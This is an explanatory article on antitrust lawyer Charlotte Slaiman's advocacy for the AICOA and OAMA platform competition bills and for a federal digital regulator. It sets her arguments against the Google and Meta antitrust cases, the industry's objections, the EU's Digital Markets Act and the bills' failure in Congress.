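# Charlotte Slaiman's advocacy for platform competition laws and a digital regulator

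## Who Charlotte Slaiman is and why she wants rules set in advance

Charlotte Slaiman is an American antitrust lawyer and technology policy advocate. From 2018 until 2024 at the latest, she worked at Public Knowledge, a non-profit advocacy group in Washington, where she pressed Congress to write rules of conduct for the largest online platforms, chiefly Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook (now Meta). American law deals with such companies mostly through antitrust lawsuits, in which an enforcer must prove market power and harm to competition each time. Slaiman also wanted ex ante rules, which forbid or require specific conduct in advance, without a lawsuit first proving monopoly. Her advocacy centred on two bills, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA) and a narrower one for app stores, the Open App Markets Act (OAMA). She called as well for a digital regulator, a proposed federal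 agency with its own experts and the power to make rules for platforms.

She began as a legislative aide to Senator Al Franken, handling competition, media and consumer privacy, and then litigated at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. When Public Knowledge hired her, it noted that her FTC work included the 2017 case against the contact-lens retailer 1-800 Contacts for manipulating Google's search-advertising auctions. An appeals court threw out the FTC's order in that case in June 2021. She started at Public Knowledge in September 2018, according to the organization. She was its competition policy director by February 2021 and still had that title when it sent her to a Senate hearing on mergers in July 2023. Public Knowledge later announced her promotion to vice president, which put her in charge of the whole policy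 team. By November 2024 she was back at the FTC as attorney adviser to Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, according to Project Liberty's *Charlotte Slaiman* (2024), a conference biography. She has since left that post, and FAS's *Charlotte Slaiman*, a profile at the Federation of American Scientists, describes her as working on how AI could benefit working people.

### Gatekeeper power

Slaiman laid out her general argument twice in 2021, before a House antitrust subcommittee on 25 February and its Senate counterpart on 21 September. She spoke for Public Knowledge both times, so the positions are the organisation's as well as hers. She started from gatekeeper power, which her September statement, *Testimony of Charlotte Slaiman* (2021), defines as dominant platforms' power over other businesses' ability to reach their customers. In the excerpt of her February testimony that Public Knowledge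 published, she borrowed a more precise test. A firm has bottleneck power when consumers mostly "single-home", meaning that they rely on one provider for an activity, and other firms can then reach them only at prohibitive cost.

On this account, size alone does not make a company a gatekeeper. If a grocery store declines to stock a product, the producer can try another store, but Slaiman argued that a business Google hides from its likely customers is in much bigger trouble.

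Several features of these markets protect gatekeepers from competition. One is the network effect, in which a service becomes more useful to each user as others join. A network of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a network with ten times the members offers roughly a hundred times the connections. A newcomer with a better product then faces what Slaiman called a chicken-and-egg problem, since it needs users to attract users. Her remedy is interoperability, which would let users of one service connect with users of another, as telephone customers already can. Economies of scale also protect gatekeepers, because once a platform is running, another user costs almost nothing to serve and brings in more data.

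Platforms also control what users see. Amazon decides which retailer wins the Buy Box, the "Buy Now" button that most shoppers click. Slaiman told the Senate that most of these shoppers do not realise that other sellers offer the same product. The other sellers are still on the site, but Amazon has arranged the page so that few people look for them, and it can continually test and refine that arrangement on its users.

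The last feature she described is data, which she said becomes more valuable when a company combines it from several sources. Google can see from her calendar and email that she has a meeting across town, and it can use Google Maps to tell her when to leave. Rivals offer a calendar, an email service, or a map, but a small company can hardly offer all three. Economists call this problem dual-market entry, meaning that a company must enter several markets at once to compete with one product.

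Slaiman went further and said that twice as much data is worth many times more to a company. She offered no measurement, and the claim is doubtful as a general rule because more data of the same kind usually brings diminishing returns (the error in a simple estimate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size). The calendar example makes a narrower and better point, that different kinds of data complement each other. Platforms argue that data ages quickly, so an entrant could soon catch up. Slaiman replied that users remain locked in, so the incumbent keeps receiving fresh data too.

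She worried most that gatekeepers would use these advantages against firms that might one day replace them. During questions in February, she distinguished competition *on* a platform from competition *against* it (House Judiciary Committee, *Reviving Competition, Part 1*, 2022). A small company often begins by selling through a platform and hopes to build direct relationships with its customers later. A platform that can push the company down the page early on never has to compete with it.

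### What a monopolisation suit must prove

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the antitrust statute of 1890, forbids monopolising a market. It does not forbid having a monopoly. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), one of the landmarks that Cavanagh (2024), in *Deconstructing Trinko*, reviews, the Supreme Court required monopoly power plus its wilful acquisition or maintenance, as distinct from growth through a better product, business skill or luck. In practice a government suit runs roughly as follows, with the third and fourth steps in the form that a federal appeals court gave them in the Microsoft case of 2001:

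1. The government defines the relevant market, meaning the products that customers treat as real substitutes. The wider the market, the smaller the defendant's share.
2. It shows that the defendant has monopoly power there, usually through a large share that barriers to entry protect.
3. It identifies conduct that harmed competition itself. Harm to one competitor is not enough.
4. The defendant may offer a legitimate reason for the conduct, for instance that users prefer the design. The government must then rebut that reason or show that the harm outweighs it.
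5. If the government wins, the judge holds further proceedings on the remedy.

Self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on it, fits this sequence badly. The economist Hal Singer, who testified alongside Slaiman in February, explained that this is because courts too often look for a restraint that reaches outside the firm and raises consumer prices. A platform that ranks its own product first imposes no contract on anyone, and the product may be free. Slaiman concluded in September that discrimination of this kind "would be very difficult to stop using our existing antitrust laws".

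She gave two reasons that concern the law itself. The first was that courts, she said, had purposefully narrowed the antitrust statutes through precedent. The clearest example is the law on refusals to deal, though she did not go into it. *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) explains that, by default, a firm can lawfully refuse to deal with rivals so long as it decides alone, and liability is the exception. The Supreme Court read that exception narrowly in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), and defendants have relied on the ruling ever since.

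Enforcers dispute how much *Trinko* rules out. Kades, in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Michael Kades Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks*, called the decision "far less than it appears". Jonathan Kanter, who formerly ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, wrote *Antitrust for the AI Era* (2026), which lists three monopolisation rulings by appeals courts since 2020. In one, the judges rejected Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had ended claims based on a duty to deal with rivals. Both men have an interest in reading antitrust law broadly, but the rulings Kanter lists are real.

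In Facebook's case, by contrast, Judge James Boasberg dismissed a suit by New York and other states in June 2021, holding among other things that Facebook had no general duty to give rivals access to its platform. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023. In September 2021 Slaiman described Facebook's cutting off of potential rivals as a pillar of the FTC's parallel suit. Four months later Boasberg rejected that part of the suit because Facebook had dropped the policy in 2018. Her "very difficult" was a fair description of the law, at least on withheld access.

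Her second legal reason is what she called a "myopic focus on price" and other easily quantified effects, which leaves out lost innovation and lost choice. Later events give this reason less support, because a judge found an illegal monopoly in Google search even though consumers use it for free. But he also found that Google could raise prices for advertisers without losing them, so he had price evidence too, and a platform that charges nobody would be a harder case.

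Dual-market entry is a barrier to entry. Slaiman did not present it as a defect of lawsuits, though it is sometimes listed with these two reasons. It makes delay more harmful, because if rivals cannot easily enter during a long case, nothing else restrains the platform. She told the House that the longer Congress waited, "the more competition we are losing", and agreed with the subcommittee's chair that fines, even in the billions, usually fail to change how these companies behave.

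Slaiman also welcomed the antitrust cases against Google and Facebook, and she called for stronger antitrust law across the whole economy alongside rules for platforms.

### The record since 2021

Three federal suits have now gone far enough to test her claim.

| Suit | Filed | Ruling on liability | Remedy | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search | October 2020 | August 2024: illegal monopoly | September 2025: no sale of Chrome | Both sides appealing |
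| Meta, purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp | December 2020 | November 2025: FTC lost | None | FTC appealing |
| Google, advertising technology | January 2023 | April 2025: illegal monopoly | September 2026: changes of conduct, no breakup | Google appealing |

The record supports Slaiman most clearly on how long cases take. The search case centered on Google's payments to Apple and others to be the default search engine. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google almost four years after the complaint and took another year to decide on remedies. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying for default placement, though not on exclusive terms. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, both sides then asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026. That is more than six years after the suit began. State enforcers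 want the payments banned. In a filing covered in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, they argue that without a ban Google remains free to use the gains from its past anticompetitive conduct to buy future default placements.

The FTC lost the Meta case at the first two steps of the sequence. Boasberg held that the agency had to prove a present monopoly, and found that Facebook and Instagram now compete with TikTok and YouTube. The market changed during the five years between complaint and judgment, which can be read as a harm caused by delay. But Slaiman's account of network effects suggests that the market should hardly have been able to change. TikTok had nothing like Facebook's web of friends and grew anyway, by recommending videos from strangers. Her theory has more trouble explaining this than any other fact, at least in social media. The same problem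 does not necessarily arise with app stores or Amazon's marketplace, where sellers still have to go through the platform. The ruling may also be overturned. Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* covers the business lobby's effort to stop the appeals court from reviving the suit.

The advertising technology case is the best evidence against her view. It concerned the tools that websites use to sell advertising space and the auctions that fill it. Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to order a breakup on 2 September 2026, Google's second such reprieve in a year, according to ABC News's *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). In the full opinion, summarised in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*, she called divestiture "neither realistic nor needed" and added that disruption from AI could overtake a long effort to dismantle the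 business. But she ordered Google to make its tools work with competing ones, give publishers more data about the auctions and appoint an internal compliance monitor. These changes aim to limit Google's ability to favour itself over rivals, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*.

So a Section 2 suit can end in something close to a rule against self-preferencing. This one took three years and eight months, and the order covers a single business that brings in about 8% of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google is appealing and has asked another court to pause a trial of publishers' own claims. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that the publishers oppose the pause.

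Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that federal enforcers are now "0-3" in their attempts to break up large technology companies, although the government proved an illegal monopoly in two of the three cases. In September 2021, Slaiman asked Congress to let enforcers sue to separate a line of business that creates a conflict of interest. Judges have since been reluctant to order such separations under existing law.

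Critics take the same cases as proof that existing law works. Tad Lipsky, a former acting head of the FTC's competition bureau, told the February hearing that he saw no systemic failure, and that changing the law before the pending suits finished would show distrust of the courts. Hendrix (2021), in *Legislation looms as vectors of US antitrust debate become clear*, quotes him calling legislation "unwarranted or at least premature". John Thorne, a litigator who has worked for both plaintiffs and defendants, said at the same hearing that the early Google cases were good under current law, and he was right about liability in search. Like Slaiman, Thorne complained that the public goes without competition during the years a case takes, but his answer was more money for enforcers and faster trials. The Justice Department called the September order "a significant victory".

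Other critics think the suits should have failed altogether. Google told the appeals court that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law, as MediaPost reported in *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Reason's *Judge rejects Trump administration's plan to break up Google's ad business* (2026) treats the advertising case as punishment for building the best product. If the appeals judges agree, Lipsky may still trust the courts, but the argument that Section 2 already restrains the platforms will lose its two main examples.

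The suits cannot show that ex ante rules would have done better, because Congress has passed none for these platforms. A company that fights a monopoly case for six years could also fight over the meaning of a statute. The suits also have not tested the example Slaiman chose for the Senate. The FTC's suit against Amazon, which is still awaiting trial, should do so. It challenges, among other things, Amazon's practice of keeping sellers out of the Buy Box when they charge less elsewhere.

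## The American Innovation and Choice Online Act and the Open App Markets Act

AICOA and OAMA came closer than any other bills to giving Slaiman the rules she wanted. AICOA would ban self-preferencing by the largest platforms. It would also stop them from using their business users' non-public data to compete with those users. OAMA, which deals only with app stores, would require Apple and Google to accept other payment systems and app stores on their phones and let users choose their defaults.

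The week the Senate Judiciary Committee voted on AICOA, *We Can Have a Better Internet If We Allow Competition to Flourish* (Slaiman, 2022) described two ways to tilt a platform's results. A platform can promote its own competing product, or it can demote a company it fears will outgrow it, even if it has no rival product. Slaiman had raised this worry with the House in 2021. She now cited the economist Susan Athey, who had told the FTC that the main viable way into these markets is to offer one piece of what a platform offers, such as local reviews.

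That July, *Antitrust Bills Will Unleash America's Innovation Economy* (Slaiman, 2022) presented a ban on self-preferencing as more modest than Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to break up the companies. Slaiman argued, without giving figures, that investors saw no room for new companies in search, social networking, e-commerce or mobile apps, and that the two bills would bring investors back. Her claim in January that search results would show "what's best for you" went further than the bill, because a ranking can treat every company alike and still give users poor results.

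### How AICOA would work

The sponsors rewrote AICOA before reintroducing it in June 2026, after Slaiman had left Public Knowledge. The new text, the U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, keeps the core of the versions she backed. It applies to online platforms whose owners have averaged at least $175 billion in annual revenue over two years. A platform must also reach 34% of Americans over the age of 12 each month (roughly 95 million people, on 2020 census figures) or have paying subscribers in 34% of households (roughly 43 million, on the same figures). The 2022 and 2023 versions required 50 million users a month (or 100,000 business users) and $550 billion in US sales or market value, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026).

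The number of companies this covers is not entirely clear. CCIA's *The Case Against Outdated AICOA Bill Has Only Gotten Stronger* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association, counts five that the European Union already regulates in a similar way. But the revenue test includes offline sales. Walmart passes it easily and hosts outside sellers on its website, so whether Walmart is covered would depend on how many people use the site each month.

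The bill lists seven kinds of conduct. For most of them, the platform carries the burden of proof on harm to competition.

| Conduct by a covered platform | Who must prove what |
|---|---|
| Favouring its own products, limiting rivals' ability to compete, or enforcing its terms of service unequally | Enforcer must prove material harm to competition |
| Denying rivals access to features that its own products use | Platform must prove no material harm |
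| Making access or good placement depend on buying its other products | Platform must prove no material harm |
| Using business users' non-public data to compete with them, or keeping their own data from them | Platform must prove no material harm |
| Stopping users from changing defaults, unless security or the platform's functioning requires it | Platform must prove no material harm |
| Ranking or displaying its own products more favourably, except under neutral standards | Platform must prove no material harm |
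| Retaliating against people who report suspected violations of law | Harm to competition is irrelevant |

Suppose Google puts its own map above the results whenever someone searches for a restaurant, and a rival map service appears further down. Google Search is large enough to be a covered platform. The rival counts as a business user if it relies on Google to reach customers. The conduct falls under two of the bans, the general one on self-preferencing and the specific one on ranking. A government lawyer would surely choose the ranking ban, because it does not require proof of harm.

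Google could reply that its map ranked first under a neutral standard, such as a quality score that any map service could earn. A slot that only Google Maps can fill would fail that test. Google would then have to prove it more likely than not that the placement does not materially harm competition. The bill defines material harm as any actual or reasonable risk of lessening competition that is more than trivial. Google might meet this burden by showing that most people open a map app directly, so placement in search results hardly matters to rivals.

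If that failed, Google's one remaining defence would be that its conduct was necessary to obey the law, to protect safety, privacy or security, or to prevent fraud or spam. Google would have to show this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require, and also show that it had no less anticompetitive way to achieve the same end. The defence does not cover convenience, so the map would probably not qualify.

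In a Sherman Act suit over the same map, the government would first have to prove that a market exists and that Google has monopoly power in it, and Google could defend the design by showing that users prefer it. Under AICOA, the government would not have to prove a market or monopoly power, and users' preferences would count only so far as they bear on harm to competition. The sponsors' own summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA)*, accurately describes the bill as reaching conduct that "materially harms competition" but leaves out who has to prove that harm.

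A platform that loses would pay between 1% and 10% of its US revenue for the period of the violation. Under the bill, federal judges would also have to "endeavor" to issue a final judgment within a year of the complaint. That deadline would also apply to ordinary antitrust suits that the federal government brings against covered platforms, so it directly addresses Slaiman's complaint about delay. However, a judge who missed it would face no consequence.

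### What OAMA adds

Consumers worldwide spent $92 billion in Apple's App Store in 2024 and almost $36 billion in Google's, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Blumenthal, Lee, Klobuchar, and Durbin Introduce Bipartisan Antitrust Bill* (2025). Developers have complained for years about commissions of up to 30% and about Apple's rules against telling customers of cheaper offers elsewhere. OAMA would protect their right to advertise those offers and give their apps access to the phone features they need. It would also protect sideloading, or installing apps from outside the official store.

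Litigation has already achieved part of what OAMA would require. When senators reintroduced the bill in June 2025, the Coalition for App Fairness, a developers' group, said that American consumers were benefiting from a recent court decision on alternative ways to pay. The ruling came in a suit by Epic Games, according to PYMNTS's *US House Bill Seeks to Open Apple and Google App Stores*, which covers the App Store Freedom Act, a House bill that closely resembles OAMA. Legislation could still add more, mainly access to other app stores and sideloading.

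### Objections to the bills

Apple's main objection to rules of this kind is security. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, said that sideloading under a European law would open the "floodgates" to malware, according to MacRumors' *Upcoming EU Sideloading Bill Would 'Cripple the Privacy and Security Protections'* (2022). Don't Break What Works (2025), a CCIA campaign, made a similar argument against OAMA. Slaiman answered indirectly in a June 2023 statement for Public Knowledge on AICOA, where she listed privacy among the things on which platforms would have to compete. That competition could well develop over several years, but it would not help somebody who installs a malicious app before then.

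John Bergmayer, the organisation's legal director, came closer to answering it. In Senator Marsha Blackburn's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a collection of endorsements for OAMA, he acknowledged that users expect their phones to protect them and added that the practices that do so can also restrict fair competition. AICOA's security defence is meant to separate protection from restriction, but it is strict. A platform must produce records, made before or during the conduct, that state the conduct's purpose and the risk. A company could lose the defence if an engineer blocks an attack first and writes up the reasons afterwards.

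Critics also fear the loss of features that combine several products. Amy Bos of NetChoice, an industry group, told Roll Call that maps in search results and pre-installed apps "could be legally challenged". The map example supports her claim, though such a challenge could fail. Slaiman, by contrast, saw the top of Google's results as less relevant material that users have to wade through. Some of the warnings were exaggerated. Industry advertisements in 2022 claimed that the bills would destroy Amazon Prime, but under the 2026 text a company would not be liable merely for offering a paid subscription with benefits.

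Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026) argues that Amazon could no longer use aggregated sales data to develop its cheap Amazon Basics products. The bill's text makes this doubtful, because it defines data as information that someone could reasonably link to a specific user or customer, which properly aggregated sales figures may not be. Much would depend on the FTC, which would have 180 days to write a fuller definition.

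The objection that AICOA requires no proof of market power is harder to answer. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made it the leading argument in the *Coalition Letter Opposing the American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, which it organised in June 2026. The signatories include Herbert Hovenkamp, one of the best-known American antitrust scholars. Public Knowledge had given its general reply in 2021, in an analysis of the House bill by two of Slaiman's colleagues. They opposed subjecting the bill to antitrust law's consumer welfare standard because the bill was meant to reach conduct that existing law had failed to stop.

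That explains why the bill leaves the test out, but it does not show that the thresholds pick the right companies. Revenue and user numbers do not measure the bottleneck power that Slaiman's own account relies on. Meta would probably be covered despite its court victory over the FTC. But the thresholds avoid years of argument over market definition, and a supporter of ex ante rules would probably accept some errors in exchange.

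### The comparison with Europe

Opponents now rely heavily on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which has bound designated gatekeepers in the European Union since March 2024. Slaiman cited it in July 2022, before it applied, as a sign that experts around the world favoured non-discrimination rules. CCIA says that compliance has cost roughly a hundred times the €1.41 million per platform per year that the European Commission projected, while alternative app stores and lower prices have largely not appeared. The coalition letter puts the annual cost at about $200 million for each American gatekeeper, but that estimate also comes from CCIA, so it does not confirm the first one. For any company with enough revenue to fall under AICOA, $200 million is little more than 0.1% of sales.

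The letter also cites a survey in which small technology firms in the EU and the UK reported losing between $109,000 and $375,000 a year to delayed AI models and product launches. The survey asked about AI regulation, and the DMA does not apply in the UK, so it is weak evidence about the DMA. The weak results for app stores and prices, if CCIA reports them correctly, are a more serious problem for Slaiman's side than the costs, because she promised new competitors. So far, her opponents can cite more from Europe in their favor than she can.

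The European Commission designates gatekeepers in advance, and their duties apply whether or not a particular practice harms competition. AICOA has no such designation. An enforcer must go to court, and for every listed practice except retaliation, the platform wins if it proves its conduct is harmless. So the European record is a better guide to OAMA's rules on app stores than to AICOA's rules on ranking.

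### Why neither bill reached a vote

The House Judiciary Committee approved its version of AICOA 24 to 20 in June 2021, with members of both parties on each side. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved AICOA 16 to 6 in January 2022 and OAMA 20 to 2 in February. Neither bill reached the floor of either chamber.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, who controlled the Senate's agenda, promised a vote on AICOA by early summer, then said the bills lacked the 60 votes that most legislation needs to overcome a filibuster. The sponsors insisted they had the votes. The Los Angeles Times' *How big tech defeated the biggest antitrust push in decades*, an account based on 45 interviews, reports that the large technology companies and their trade groups spent more than $100 million on lobbying in two years. They spent another $130 million on advertising, mostly in swing states, compared with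 $2 million by the bills' supporters. David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, puts industry lobbying at $277 million but does not break the figure down.

Two Democrats from swing states, Maggie Hassan and Mark Kelly, urged their leaders to delay the vote until after the midterm elections. Others wanted changes on privacy and cybersecurity. The worst split was over content moderation, the removal of material such as hate speech and misinformation. AICOA would forbid platforms from enforcing their terms unequally against similar businesses in a way that harms competition. A group of law academics, some of whom had received money from Google, argued that this could stop platforms from removing harmful material. Four Democratic senators, identified by Techdirt as Brian Schatz, Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Tammy Baldwin, asked Klobuchar to fix the clause.

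Public Knowledge replied in May 2022 that the clause covered only discrimination that harms competition, and that only federal and state enforcers could sue. It added that OAMA would not require a store to carry any app. It wanted to keep the clause in AICOA because, without it, Google could push Uber down its search results just before launching a competitor, and the bans on favouring its own products might not apply. Google did not run a ride-hailing service like Uber's, but it had invested in Waymo's self-driving cars. Yelp's general counsel, Aaron Schur, dismissed the feared abuses as hypothetical and highly unlikely.

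Public Knowledge's reading of the clause is the more natural one, but a state attorney general could still bring a political case, and the platform would have to fight it even if the state eventually lost. When Grassley reintroduced AICOA in 2026, he named "censorship" first among the abuses it would address, which suggests the worried Democrats had a point. Klobuchar's staff negotiated new wording in 2022, but they could not adopt it without losing Republicans, who suspected it would protect the removal of conservative speech. Lawfare had called the coalition fragile for this reason.

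The two sides explain the bills' failure differently. The Disruptive Competition Project's *AICOA’s Failure and the Future of Competition Policy in Congress* blames privacy, security and content moderation problems that the sponsors never fixed. Dayen blames Schumer, the majority leader. His sources say that Schumer never held a private count of votes, and that OAMA was ready to go into the year-end spending bill until the party leaders took it over. A reporter then wrote that the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, had rejected OAMA, and at first attributed this claim to Schumer's office.

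The industry's explanation fits AICOA fairly well, since a dispute over one clause cost it votes, but not OAMA, which had almost unanimous support in committee and no comparable clause. The advocates were probably too confident that they had the votes. Ted Cruz voted for AICOA in committee despite reservations, and John Kennedy of Louisiana later told allies that he no longer supported it. Schumer could have settled the question by holding a vote.

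House Republican leaders had made clear that they would not take up the legislation once they controlled the chamber in January 2023. Klobuchar and Grassley reintroduced AICOA that June anyway. Slaiman welcomed the bill, arguing that fair competition would "put users back in the driver’s seat", but the Senate Judiciary Committee never took it up.

### Where the bills stand

Grassley, Klobuchar and four other senators introduced the current AICOA, S. 4746, on 10 June 2026 (U.S. Senate, *American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, 2026). Public Knowledge endorsed it. George Slover (2026) of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a supporter, told the sponsors that the bill had been revised so heavily that it needed a fresh review of whether the text was clear and workable.

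The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs. Richard Durbin, the committee's senior Democrat, is a co-sponsor. Even so, no committee vote had been reported by early December. Four of the six Republicans who opposed AICOA in 2022 still sit on the committee. OAMA was before the same committee in April 2026 and has not become law either.

Both bills will lapse when the new Congress opens in January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold the Senate by 56 to 44 and have a large majority in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Grassley will lose the chair. The roundup lists investigations that incoming Democratic chairs have promised into subjects including AI companies, chips, data centres and Elon Musk's Starlink, but none into app stores or self-preferencing.

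## The proposal for a digital platform regulator

AICOA and OAMA would leave judges to decide whether a platform had broken the law, and Congress would have to amend the laws whenever platforms found a new way to exclude rivals. Slaiman also wanted a digital regulator that could write and revise rules itself. The idea is older than her advocacy. *Annotated Bibliography* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) lists more than 20 such proposals, including one by two legal scholars in 2008 for a Federal Search Commission. At Public Knowledge, the idea began with Slaiman's colleague Harold Feld, whose book *The Case for the Digital Platform Act* (Feld, 2019) called for a new federal agency to oversee platforms.

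Slaiman took up the idea within two months. In July 2019, she and Gene Kimmelman, then Public Knowledge's president, argued in *Fortune* that antitrust law can stop anticompetitive behaviour but cannot remove the economic features that make competition in these markets so difficult (Kimmelman and Slaiman, 2019). Feld called this the "starfish problem" in his testimony to a House committee that November. He warned that if enforcers break up a company but leave the market's economics alone, the monopoly will grow back, as a starfish regrows its limbs (*Testimony of Harold Feld*, 2019). His example was the telephone monopoly AT&T, which the government broke up in 1984. The industry began to consolidate again once Congress removed the legal barriers in 1996.

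In February 2021, Slaiman gave the House a narrower reason for involving an agency. She said that interoperability requirements involve "technical detail and frequent updating best suited for an agency regulator". She did not say that the agency had to be new. That September she asked the Senate for a digital regulator, but only in half a sentence of an eleven-page statement. The organisation made the broader case. In *Testimony of Chris Lewis* (2023), Kimmelman's successor told the Senate that one expert agency should handle competition, privacy and other consumer protection, and Public Knowledge set out the design in two short papers in 2024. Slaiman still worked there for at least part of this period and may well have agreed with all of it, but the details should be credited to Feld and the organisation.

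### What the agency would do

Public Knowledge's *Digital Regulator*, the earlier of the two papers, proposes an agency with rulemaking power, its own lawyers and technologists, and jurisdiction over the whole digital sector. The agency would review mergers alongside the antitrust enforcers. Its consumer protection rules would cover small companies too because, as the organisation explains in *Digital Regulator Proposal*, people feel no better when the company that cheats them is small. Its competition rules would place heavier burdens on large companies.

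The proposal requires a test of which platforms are dominant. Feld proposed the "cost of exclusion", meaning what a business would lose if a platform shut it out or ranked it very low. Under this test, a platform is not dominant if a seller would lose little by leaving it. This comes closer to measuring gatekeeper power than AICOA's revenue and user thresholds do, but it would be harder to apply because the loss differs between sellers and Feld's testimony did not say how large it would have to be.

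Feld also suggested a way to police self-preferencing without publishing the platform's ranking algorithm, because publication would help spammers. Under this method, which he called "black-box testing", a company that suspected discrimination would complain to the agency. The agency would get access to the platform's code, test it and decide whether there were grounds for an investigation, without showing the code to the complainant. The agency would probably also need the platform's data, because code alone may reveal little about how a ranking system treats a particular seller.

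The closest bill in Congress was the Digital Platform Commission Act, which Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced in 2022. He reintroduced it in May 2023 with Peter Welch of Vermont. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) with Public Knowledge's 2024 design.

| | Public Knowledge | Bennet and Welch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All digital platforms | Exempts small platforms and news organisations |
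| Interoperability | Platforms must connect with competitors through open interfaces | Commission decides whether to set standards for the most important platforms |
| Self-preferencing | Banned | Commission decides whether to require algorithms free of anticompetitive bias |
| Risky algorithms | Mandatory tests for discrimination and fairness | Commission decides whether to require audits |
| Content moderation | Agency writes guidelines within the First Amendment | Commission decides whether to require transparent policies and public assessments of harmful content |

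Public Knowledge wanted the main duties in the statute, but the bill leaves far more to the commission. Once the Senate had confirmed three of the five commissioners, the commission would have 180 days to decide whether to write most of these rules, and it could lawfully decide against writing any of those in the table. A hostile or timid commission could do much less damage if the duties were in the statute, but Congress would have to agree on them first.

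### Interoperability as a test case

In her September testimony, Slaiman distinguished three duties that Congress could impose on a dominant social network. Interoperability would let people who left Facebook for a new service still exchange messages with friends who stayed. Data portability would let them take their photos and posts with them. Delegation, which Slaiman called "delegatability", would let users appoint a third party to manage their privacy settings and other choices across several platforms. Portability is probably the easiest to require, but it would not bring a user's friends to the new service, and Slaiman acknowledged that it would not be enough to start competition by itself.

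Her model was the ACCESS Act, a bill with sponsors from both parties in both chambers. It would have required large platforms to let users move their data and to connect with competing services. According to Slaiman, it would also have limited how much data companies could collect through these connections, barred them from commercialising that data and let the FTC write privacy rules for it. Such limits matter because when someone leaves Facebook for a competing service, that service would receive messages from friends who stayed on Facebook and never chose the new service.

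If the law required Facebook to connect with a new network, someone would have to decide which functions the connection must cover (only messages, or also groups and event invitations) and what format the data should travel in. Slaiman would have opened the connection only to companies that met baseline privacy and safety requirements, so someone would have to check those too. If Facebook then redesigned its messages and the connection stopped working, an outsider could hardly tell whether the change was an honest improvement or sabotage without examining the software. Facebook might also cut the new network off and cite a security breach. If the dispute took a year, the network might have no users left by the end.

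A judge could rule on each of these disputes, but only after one side filed a motion and both sides hired experts, and the ruling would bind only the parties. An agency with engineers could test the connection itself and change the standard for every platform at once. Facebook's history suggests that such disputes would be common. Feld cited reports, based on leaked emails, that Facebook had encouraged developers to build on its interfaces and later proposed cutting some developers off unless they spent at least £250,000 a year on its mobile advertising.

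Courts can require some interoperability, and Judge Brinkema has ordered something similar for Google's advertising tools. But those tools serve professional customers, and a social network has more functions and changes them more often. Slaiman was right that interoperability needs continuing technical supervision. The ACCESS Act would have given rulemaking to the FTC, however, so her favourite example does not show that a new agency must do the supervising.

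### Why not enlarge an existing agency?

Public Knowledge argued that the FTC lacks experience with platforms and tends to act after the harm is done. It also worried that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, cable and broadcasting companies, might favour the networks it already oversees if it also regulated platforms. The Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2023) added that the FTC and the Justice Department have to monitor the whole economy.

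Congress could pay the FTC to hire the same engineers, which weakens the argument that a new agency is needed for its expertise. Public Knowledge acknowledged this but said a new agency would "likely be more cost-effective", without giving figures. The better argument concerns legal powers. Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* (2025) reported that Feld and a colleague preferred creating a new agency under a new statute, "difficult as it is", to stretching an old statute or an old agency. But a new statute could also give new powers to the FTC. According to Tech Policy Press, a rival House bill of 2022 would have put a bureau for digital services inside the FTC.

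All of these proposals would keep antitrust enforcement. Lewis's model was the AT&T breakup, in which the FCC's involvement gave the judge a wider range of remedies. He thought a digital regulator could likewise check a defendant's technical claims and fix a remedy that fell short. Such a regulator would have been useful in the Google cases, where judges had to work out the technical remedies without one.

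But regulation can also weaken antitrust law. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court treated the existence of telecommunications regulators as a reason not to extend antitrust liability, even though the 1996 telecommunications law expressly preserved the antitrust laws. The Bennet-Welch bill contains a similar clause, but Google's lawyers would surely still cite *Trinko*. If Congress wanted both regulation and antitrust enforcement, it would need to tell courts explicitly not to treat one as a substitute for the other.

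### Moss's argument about courts and regulators

The economist Diana Moss criticized the new AICOA in *The Unpopular Reintroduction of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (Moss, 2026), published by the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank. She called the bill sector regulation "masquerading as antitrust". She argued that courts are poorly suited to examining technical conduct, and that only a sector regulator such as the FCC would have the expertise, rulemaking power and compliance systems to enforce the bill well. She thought its sponsors had turned to the courts because such a regulator had little political support.

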